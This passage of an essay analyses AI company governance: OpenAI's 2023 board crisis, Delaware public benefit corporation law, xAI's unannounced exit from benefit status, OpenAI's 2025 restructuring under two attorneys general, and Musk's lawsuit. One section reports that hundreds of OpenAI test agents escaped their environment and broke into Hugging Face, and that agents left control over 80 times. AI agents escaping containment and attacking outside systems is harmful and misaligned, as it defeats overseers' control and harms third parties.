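The staff were decisive, but mainly because Microsoft had offered to hire them together. AI companies were competing for them, so they could easily have found other jobs without its offer, but they would probably have scattered among several employers, which few of them can have wanted. Microsoft also needed the staff, because without them it could have objected as a supplier with $13 billion at stake, but it had no seat on the board.

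Microsoft's computing power made the offer credible. Altman had told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would paralyse OpenAI's work, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Microsoft doesn't appear to have needed to threaten to cut off that access. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the departing employees could have continued much of the same work. Nadella testified that if OpenAI imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear."

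That left the directors with a bad choice. Even if they accepted Toner's argument that the mission could survive OpenAI's destruction, holding firm would have led most of the people doing the work to continue it at a company that answered to ordinary shareholders, leaving the nonprofit in control of very little. Cash hardly mattered over five days. The directors' votes still gave them some leverage, because Altman needed the board's agreement to return, and he initially came back without a seat on it. But the employees and Microsoft together could come close to overriding the board, a power that OpenAI's founders had never written into its structure.

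### Collective egoism or a bungled dismissal?

A follower of Niebuhr could say that collective egoism defeated the board's check on the company. When the board acted, OpenAI's employees were expecting a chance to sell some of their shares to outside investors. After the dismissal, investors began withdrawing from such deals and considered valuing the shares at zero. The sale went through in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million.

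*Amoral Drift* calls the employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders", people or firms that a company cannot do without and that stand to share in its profits. OpenAI had denied its investors a vote while giving profit shares to people with far more power to harm it.

Loyalty, like money, gave employees a reason to sign the letter against the board. They posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and in the letter they accused the board of undermining "our mission and company". An employee who signed could protect colleagues, the mission and a large payout without deciding which mattered most. Niebuhr thought unselfish people come to serve a selfish group in this way.

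Toner and McCauley later moved toward this view, writing in *The Economist* in 2024 that companies' self-regulation would be unenforceable under such profit incentives without government oversight. They may well be right, though the argument also makes their own conduct look less important.

Sworn testimony gives reasons not to assume that the signatories acted out of greed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety, according to Sarkari Forms. Sutskever said he had been trying to save OpenAI from destruction. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that he called his reversal a "Hail Mary". He also denied having worried about his shares, which were worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI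 exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The denial is convenient for him, but he had already risked those shares by voting to dismiss Altman.

The other explanation is that the directors had a sound power and used it badly. They asked about 770 people to accept the loss of a popular chief executive and gave them only a sentence about candour as the reason. MacLellan (2023) accused them of "massively bungling" the dismissal. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Toner blamed Murati for refusing to defend a decision that her own complaints had helped to bring about. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Both criticisms may be fair, but the directors should have found out whether Murati would support them before they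 appointed her interim chief executive.

Some of these mistakes came from the board's weak position. The directors depended on Altman's subordinates for information, and they found it hard to consult widely because they feared he would block the dismissal if he heard of it. A board with its own investigators could have checked the memo quietly. The need for secrecy does not explain why the directors still gave no examples after Friday, when Altman already knew. They may have been protecting Murati or worrying about lawsuits.

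If money drove the revolt, employees who expected the most from the share sale should have signed earlier than colleagues in similar jobs who expected little. Nearly everyone signed, so the total number of signatures can't show this, but comparing signing times with the size of each person's holding might. Messages that staff sent before Microsoft made its offer would also help, particularly any in which they asked for reasons and said what would satisfy them. Nadella's messages might show whether he would have backed a successor who had the staff's confidence.

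Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost any other employee, yet both signed the letter. This is the best evidence so far on whether an explanation would have helped, and it counts against the idea that publishing the memo would have been enough. But they signed when the company was already in danger of collapse, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what would have happened if the directors had arrived on Friday with a full explanation and a willing successor. The directors' bungling probably explains why the revolt spread so quickly, and the combined interests of staff and Microsoft explain why the directors had so little room for mistakes. Even a well-prepared board would have needed most of the staff to stay, and it had no legal power to make them.

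## Public benefit corporation law, and xAI's exit from it

OpenAI's board lost its fight with Sam Altman even though no investor could vote it out. The public benefit corporation (PBC) is a milder check. Shareholders elect the directors as in any other company, and the law changes only what the directors are supposed to weigh. Anthropic is a PBC, OpenAI's business became one in October 2025, and xAI was one until it dropped the status without publicizing the change.

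### What directors have to balance

Delaware, where most venture-backed American start-ups incorporate, created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in August 2013. The rules are in the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of the Delaware Code (Title 8, sections 361 to 368). Under section 361, a PBC follows ordinary corporate law except where the subchapter adds to it.

Section 362 requires the founders to name at least one specific public benefit in the company's charter. This benefit can be almost any good effect, from artistic to technological, on people or interests other than the shareholders. The Future of Life Institute (2026) records Anthropic's as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

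The main duty, in section 365, requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. The section sets no weights or order of priority. Suppose a laboratory's directors learn that six more months of safety testing would cost shareholders $500 million. They can order the testing and tell investors that the law obliged them to consider the public, or skip it and tell the public that they considered its interests but gave more weight to the $500 million.

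A court would probably uphold either decision. Directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and avoid a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is close to the business judgment rule, under which Delaware judges defer to careful and disinterested decisions at any company.

The test for a conflict of interest is also lenient. Under section 365, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict when balancing shareholders' interests against the public's, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. A founder with billions of dollars in shares can therefore count as disinterested when making that decision. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, by contrast, a director with a financial stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

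Directors also face little personal financial risk. Delaware allows a charter to excuse them from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. A director without a conflict of interest who balances competing interests badly is not considered disloyal or in bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter provides otherwise. A successful plaintiff might still win a court order requiring the company to take or stop an action.

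Section 366 requires the company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its public benefit and the people it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board picks both the objectives and the standards, so it judges the company by its own criteria. A charter can require yearly reports, publication or an outside standard, but the section requires none of these and sets no penalty for a late or empty report.

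The notice rules in sections 362, 364 and 366 also require share certificates and notices of shareholder meetings to disclose that the company is a PBC. They don't require comparable notice to the people the company affects, although those people can look up its charter.

### Who can sue, and how much stock they need

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold is therefore the lower one at any listed company worth more than $100 million.

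| Value of the company | Stake needed if unlisted | Stake needed if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $2 million |
| $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million |

Anthropic moved from the middle column to the last one when it listed its shares in November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). At that price, plaintiffs would need 24,097 shares to reach $2 million. They can pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each, worth $8,300 a person, would have enough. If the price rose to $100, they would need 20,000 shares.

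Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts Anthropic's value in its last private funding round, in May, at $965 billion. A 2% stake would have been worth $19.3 billion, which only a very large investor or a founder could have held. (The $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted figure, which includes shares people have a right to acquire later, so 2% of the existing shares would be worth somewhat less than $30 billion.) In this one respect, going public made Anthropic's mission easier to enforce, although it usually sounds like bad news for a company's mission.

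The requirement is still stricter than the one for most shareholder suits. Shareholders often bring derivative suits, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf. Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* points out that Delaware's general rule for these suits sets no minimum holding, so someone with one share can sue an ordinary company's directors for disloyalty. The general rule does require the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision. A charity worried about AI could buy 24,097 Anthropic shares today and challenge later decisions, but it probably couldn't challenge last year's.

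Anyone suing to enforce the public benefit would have to do so as a shareholder, because the public has no standing. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. Someone injured by a product can still bring an ordinary claim, perhaps for negligence, but she can't sue the directors for giving her interests too little weight. Anthropic's stated purpose refers to humanity, but this doesn't give members of the public standing to enforce it. The subchapter also doesn't give the attorney general the enforcement role that charity law does.

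### The vote to join or leave

At first, Delaware made it hard for companies to become public benefit corporations. In 2013 the owners of 90% of a company's shares had to approve the change, and in 2015 the state lowered this to two-thirds. Giving up the status also required approval from two-thirds. The act that created the form gave appraisal rights to shareholders who dissented when a company adopted it, so they could demand a price set by a court for their shares.

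In 2020 Delaware removed the special voting requirements for becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) or ceasing to be one. A company can now do either through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve. In a company with 100 million voting shares, opponents of giving up PBC status now need 50 million to block the change, up from just over 33.3 million. Section 363, which used to contain the voting rules, now only prevents a nonprofit without stock from merging with a PBC, which closes one route by which a business could absorb a charity.

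Making it easier to become a public benefit corporation presumably attracted companies that could never have persuaded 90% of their investors. But making it easier to leave lets shareholders vote to end the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests against other people's. The board must propose the change first, so whoever elects the directors can prevent it. A charter can add protection by requiring a larger vote or giving a class of shares a veto. Without such a provision, a founder who controls both the board and most of the votes can drop public benefit status without anyone else's agreement.

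### Few lawsuits and private reports

Courts have had few chances to explain what the balance requires. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* found in 2025 that there had been "very little public litigation" against directors over their companies' purposes, and reported that scholars doubted these laws could hold directors to account if they served only shareholders. The shortage of lawsuits is probably because hardly anyone is both able and willing to sue, though it could also mean that directors are behaving well. An investor would have to pay to argue that the company had put too much weight on her financial interests, before a judge who will defer to the directors.

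Delaware lets companies withhold the reports from everyone except shareholders, so evidence on them is hard to gather. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the company failed to write one or just didn't publish it.

Learning whether PBCs behave differently from other companies is even harder, because companies choose whether to become PBCs. A founder who cares about her workers or customers may register a PBC and treat them well, but she might have treated them just as well under an ordinary charter. The most informative companies would be those that changed form while their leaders and business stayed the same. xAI did this twice, but it was so young and secretive that its case is better evidence of whether anyone was watching the company than of how the form affects behavior.

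### xAI joins, leaves and keeps the name

Elon Musk founded xAI after leaving OpenAI, saying that large technology companies put profit ahead of safety. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's business register, shows that xAI filed ordinary for-profit articles on March 9, 2023. The Future of Life Institute, drawing on research by the legal nonprofit LASST, says xAI became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation, in April. If that date is right, the change came after the evening of April 14, when the register still showed only the ordinary articles. The Information, which first reported the change, relied on a filing from late November that may have recorded a change the company had already made.

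xAI's stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada's law looks stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* describes a yearly assessment by an outsider and a published report. The official description that Fan and Nguyen quote is looser, since it speaks of assessing the benefit against a third-party standard, which a company might apply to itself. Companies may also leave financial and proprietary information out of their reports.

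Fan and Nguyen add that Musk was xAI's only director. The duty to consider society's interests therefore fell to the company's founder alone.

In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again to end its benefit status, and did not announce the change. One guess is that some investors wanted it, since xAI announced a $6 billion funding round that month, which valued the company at $24 billion. But Anthropic has raised far more as a PBC, so the form can't deter investors much. An equally plausible guess is that xAI wanted to avoid publishing the report Nevada requires of benefit corporations.

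Six months later xAI joined Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission. xAI's *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed on November 14, called the company "a Nevada benefit corporation" and said it was suing so that AI would develop safely "for all stakeholders and society at large". In a verified complaint, a party swears that the facts are true. xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on May 22, 2025, repeated the description. A court order limited what the lawyers could change in that version. They may not have known that xAI had changed its status, but someone at the company must have, because someone had filed the amendment that changed it.

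Others made the same mistake. OpenAI (2025) called xAI a public benefit corporation in an April court filing, although it had reason to look for weaknesses in its opponent's story. Fortune (2025) listed xAI among the industry's PBCs in May, and Fan and Nguyen described it as one in a law journal that spring.

xAI's decision to give up its public benefit status became public on August 25, 2025, about 15 months after the change, when LASST published its findings and CNBC reported them. Three days later xAI sued a former employee, and its *Complaint* (2025) described the company simply as "a Nevada corporation".

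xAI had also bought X, Musk's social media company, in March 2025, in a share deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Fan and Nguyen observe that Musk was on both sides of the deal and question whether it was fair to both sets of shareholders. They also worry that people's posts would be used to train AI without their consent. A benefit corporation would have had to consider those people, but Musk was xAI's only director, so it is hard to believe that the outcome would have been different. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI.

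### Can a permission restrain anyone?

The best argument for the form is that a PBC's directors can't cite a legal duty to maximize shareholder value as an excuse for dropping social commitments. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose theory *Amoral Drift* summarizes, argue that companies shed these commitments partly because directors think they have such a duty. The form probably helps most when someone offers to buy the company. Once an ordinary company's directors decide to sell it for cash, Delaware courts expect them to seek the best price, whereas a PBC's directors have grounds for preferring a lower bid from a more careful buyer.

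Outside a sale, the PBC form adds less because the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board that spends money on safety, as long as it can connect the spending to the company's long-term interests. Most boards can do this, and *Amoral Drift* reports that some scholars therefore regard PBCs as nearly redundant.

Defenders also value the PBC form as a signal to employees and investors that the directors may put the purpose first. But a signal is informative only if it is harder to send when it is false, and a cynical founder can register a PBC as easily as a sincere one. The embarrassment of leaving might give the commitment some value, though xAI seems to have avoided that embarrassment for 15 months. A listed company could not leave so quietly, because it would have to ask its shareholders in public.

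Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, calls the use of PBCs in AI a successful form of "ethics-washing". He complains that the companies' purposes are vague enough to justify almost anything, that their reports can stay private, and that the people they harm have no practical remedy. One of his main examples is xAI, which he criticizes for building a polluting supercomputer near a mostly Black neighbourhood in Memphis and for releasing a chatbot that praised Hitler. But xAI had stopped being a PBC more than a year before he wrote in July 2025, so its conduct that summer is no evidence of how PBCs behave. His mistake still supports his larger complaint, because even a specialist could not tell from xAI's behaviour that it was no longer a PBC.

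Marquis would keep the form and strengthen it. He wants charters to contain measurable goals with deadlines, an ethics officer with authority to halt a product, and independently audited public reports. Of these, the officer's power to halt a product comes closest to what Niebuhr would consider a check, provided the chief executive could not dismiss her for using it.

As the law stands, the public benefit corporation form mainly permits directors to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' interests. It weakens investors' control over directors and puts very little in its place, which should worry anyone who shares Niebuhr's suspicion of rulers. The mission may also fail to check the company's self-interest, because directors who believe theirs is the responsible company can count its growth as a gain for both shareholders and the public.

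Legal permission to weigh the public benefit can still help a director who already wants to say no but fears the consequences. A director appointed by a trust or charity, for example, could vote to delay a product without much fear that shareholders would win damages from her. But someone else would have to put her on the board and keep her there after the vote, because the permission does neither.

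## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the conditions set by two states

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan, proposed by its own board, to give up the nonprofit's control of the business. A new PBC would run the company, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would hold shares but, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), would have no more power than any other minority shareholder. Investors reportedly disliked nonprofit control, particularly after the directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

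No shareholders could vote the restructuring down, so its opponents turned to the two attorneys general who supervised the charity: Rob Bonta of California, where it held assets, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it was incorporated. Former employees, Nobel laureates and more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups objected. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked Bonta to halt the restructuring and move the charity's assets to independent nonprofits, a far harsher outcome than the one OpenAI got.

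On May 5, 2025, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The business would still become a PBC, and the profit caps would be removed. OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) more directly attributes it to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The states were not the only outside pressure, since Elon Musk was also suing over the conversion. But Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit's directors resisted the plan before she and Bonta did.

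### What OpenAI promised

The recapitalization took effect on October 28, 2025. A day earlier, OpenAI had signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object in return for a list of promises. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained nearly the same promises. Delaware law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

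The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares called Class N stock. As long as it keeps them, it has the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not call that power "sole". Other shareholders can help remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although they cannot remove more than a third of the board in a year. If the Foundation votes its 26% of the ordinary shares against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to favor it, so investors could remove a director for putting the mission first only if they were almost unanimous. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

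The Foundation must also approve any sale of the company, any change to its stated mission and nearly any new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock, and doing so would end all these powers.

On most subjects, Delaware law gives the PBC's directors only a loose duty to balance the mission against shareholders' money and other interests. On "safety and security issues", however, the company's charter must require them to consider only the mission. This rule goes well beyond the PBC statute, but its scope is unclear. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the company's articles do not define safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover other conflicts, such as those over lobbying. A director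 who sincerely believes that the world is safer with OpenAI in the lead could also vote to hurry a release, citing only the mission.

The Safety and Security Committee, which has to remain part of the Foundation, can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the 2024 resolution that set out the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the committee may veto.

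The committee had four members, and Altman had left it in 2024. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had, according to Fortune (2025). But the states were now parties to the arrangement, so OpenAI could no longer quietly take those powers away.

### The same people on two boards

Kolter may not sit on the PBC's board, though he can attend its meetings and receives its papers. In October 2025 every other director of the Foundation also sat on the PBC's board. They appoint themselves, and would have to dismiss themselves if the company betrayed its mission. The states required them to take yearly training, from outside lawyers and the PBC's chief compliance officer, on the duties they owe to each board. Niebuhr did not expect education to stop a group from deceiving itself, and an annual course seems unlikely to do so.

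A more useful condition required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who served only on its board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked for the US government on testing AI models. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer at the PBC. This appears to satisfy Delaware, which asked for two directors outside the PBC's board. California's wording is "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean someone who was already a director in 2025. Bonta has little reason to insist on that reading, since a newcomer is likely to be more independent.

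Most PBC directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides which of them qualify. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that six of the ten Foundation directors serving before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, labor groups and philanthropies, has accused Altman and Adam D'Angelo, among others, of self-dealing. Altman and D'Angelo held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which does business with OpenAI, according to ArcaMax. The accusation is unproven, but such ties give even an innocent director a reason to want OpenAI to keep growing.

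### Notice and remedies

The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the PBC's control or mission, a material cut in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not begin until the notice is complete. Bonta can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto it, so he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or prepare to go to court.

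OpenAI also promised California's attorney general quarterly meetings with the PBC's senior staff and twice-yearly meetings with Foundation directors. A public report on progress toward the mission is due each year. Not For Private Gain found that the first had not appeared by September 2026, shortly before it was due.

The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It sets no fine or automatic consequence for a breach, such as a transfer of shares to the Foundation. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep a promise, and Bonta reserved all his other rights, including the power to sue the Foundation's directors if they neglect their charitable duties. His agreement not to object was conditional on OpenAI having told him everything material. The public gained no right to sue, and Bonta or a successor could end the memorandum with OpenAI's written consent.

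### What the nonprofit's shares are worth

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. New shares have since diluted these stakes. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

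The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, equivalent to about 16.6% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed. If the price were just short of the target as the deadline approached, a safety committee that delayed a major release might cost its own charity a large sum.

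The Foundation pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. At $1 billion a year, the pledge would take 25 years to fulfill. The Foundation isn't subject to the US rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be about $9.5 billion a year on a stake of this size.

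Aguilar and Bracy say that no independent appraiser confirmed that the charity got a fair price for the profit rights it gave up. Jennings did hire the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser, so the states did not rely on OpenAI's figures alone, but her announcement includes no valuation.

A rough comparison is still possible if we assume that OpenAI eventually pays out $5 trillion to everyone with a claim on it, and that the nonprofit's new shares stay at 22.3%. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received whatever exceeded the caps. We also assume that the caps totaled $500 billion, which is a guess because the reported $100 billion covers only the earliest investors.

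| What happens to the old caps | Nonprofit under the old caps | Nonprofit with the new shares |
|---|---|---|
| They stay at $500 billion | $4.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| They rise by 20% a year, ten times | $1.9 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| They rise by 20% a year, thirteen times | Nothing | $1.1 trillion |

The second and third rows use the yearly increase that journalists reported in 2023. The warrant would probably add nothing at this valuation, because after the March 2026 share issue, a tenfold increase in the share price would imply a company worth about $5.8 trillion.

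If the caps were going to stay fixed, the nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received from enormous success in exchange for a share of more ordinary success. With caps of $500 billion, the new shares are the better deal only if OpenAI pays out less than about $640 billion. If the caps were going to keep rising, the exchange looks much fairer, and after twelve increases the nonprofit would be better off with the shares. Defenders can also argue that investors might never have financed a $5 trillion company under caps. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the old terms.

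### The safety committee's record

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever held up a release. In May 2026 he testified that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had delayed others, according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. This is the best evidence that the committee works as a check. But Kolter did not say which models these were, and some of the delays may have come before the restructuring. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have released the models sooner without the committee's requests. He said that nobody had pushed back, which could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee had not yet asked for anything that would cost the company much money.

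A harder challenge came that July, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its tests three days later. It learned that its agents were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

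It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. The committee's best-defined power is to halt a release, which would not have helped because OpenAI was still testing these models. Its authority also covers development, so it could probably have demanded a pause if it had known what was happening.

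A committee of part-time directors needs staff to investigate for it, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any of its own. The memorandum requires the PBC to supply any people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and gives the Foundation's board the final decision if the two disagree. The Foundation could therefore get investigators by insisting on them. If it hasn't, the most likely reason is that its directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the PBC's board, don't think they need any. Taylor testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can stop the company's products.

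At the end of September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Shelving a finished model presumably lost OpenAI sales and some prestige. Whether it was a costly decision in the sense used here depends on who made it. OpenAI has not publicly credited the committee, and management may have decided on its own. In September Bonta also announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), so the company had its own reasons to be careful.

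In October three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed appealed to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and denied being the source of a leak to the press. They are not neutral about their own dismissal, but a committee without investigators depends on people like them to report problems, so it has a practical interest in finding out whether they are right.

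Christiano's arrival should at least help with expertise. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but his committee has given outsiders very little to verify.

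### California goes to court

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued over the Hugging Face attack, naming as defendants both the PBC and the Foundation that was supposed to oversee it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta sued under two laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, meaning conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Both laws also apply to companies with no charity above them.

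The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger figure, but OpenAI probably has more to fear from the orders and the loss of profits.

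OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls that engagement stonewalling in his complaint, and says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, the regular meetings OpenAI promised in 2025 did not give him the information he needed.

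### Is the Foundation's control illusory?

When OpenAI announced the recapitalization, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Taken literally, his claim was too strong, since the directors tried to do so in 2023 and Kolter has since testified to two formal delays. But the 2023 attempt failed, and the next board proposed giving up the nonprofit's control altogether.

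OpenAI replies that the Foundation controls the company and that its safety committee governs practices company-wide. Jennings said that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security", and Bonta promised to watch closely whether OpenAI kept to its mission. These answers show that the Foundation has legal powers, but Weissman questioned whether anyone would use them against the company's wishes. Since the restructuring, there has been no public case in which the Foundation clearly did.

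The states refused the December 2024 plan, which the nonprofit's own directors had not done. Unlike the directors in 2023, the attorneys general were not vulnerable to employees' threats to resign and did not depend on Microsoft's servers. This fits Niebuhr's view that a group gives way to a power outside itself. However, giving way may not have constrained OpenAI much. Investors valued the company at $852 billion within five months of the recapitalization, which suggests that they didn't expect the Foundation to interfere very often.

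The states also settled for less than the old structure had promised. The profit caps disappeared, and the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI, except through its powers over safety and the choice of directors. Niebuhr thought no government was impartial, and California had interests of its own. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in the state alongside the concessions on safety and charitable assets. This does not prove that Bonta traded one for the other, but being able to threaten to leave gives a company bargaining power.

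Bonta had the most leverage while OpenAI still needed him not to object, and a stock market listing may give him that leverage again. OpenAI had filed its first paperwork for a listing by July 2026, and its finance chief told employees in August that it would be public in 2027 or sooner. If the listing requires changes that weaken the Class N shares, the Foundation will have to approve them in writing and give Bonta 21 days' notice. EyesOnOpenAI has asked federal regulators to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses the risks in its governance. A member of the coalition also wants Bonta to revisit the memorandum before the listing, according to the Economic Security Project. The Foundation has not publicly confirmed that its powers, or its committee's contract with the PBC, will survive the listing unchanged.

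## Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose in court instead of relying on the attorneys general. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million in its early years, and he argued that these gifts created a charitable trust, whose terms Sam Altman and Greg Brockman broke by building a business on top of the nonprofit. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then filed a new suit in federal court that August.

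Musk gave most of the money in quarterly payments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017, according to the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). Another $12.7 million covered OpenAI's office rent until September 2020.

### Can a donor hold a charity to its purpose?

A charitable trust needs a donor who intends to create one, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. OpenAI disputed the purpose. If someone gives a hospital money for its general use, the hospital owns the money and the donor has no further say. A gift for medical research can create a trust, even if the hospital was already doing medical research. Musk said he gave on two conditions, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source, which means publishing its technology for anyone to use. OpenAI's lawyers said the money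 came without conditions.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She added that if a trust did exist, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, was more doubtful, telling Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting, just as a parent cannot choose a grown child's career.

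Musk also needed the right to sue. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to trustees and others with a "special interest", partly because relying on the attorney general alone was impractical. It excluded the general public to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, which had taken the money without hiring anyone qualified for the post. The *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, denied donors the right to sue in its 1959 version but granted it in 2012. Gonzalez Rogers relied on these authorities in ruling that Musk could sue.

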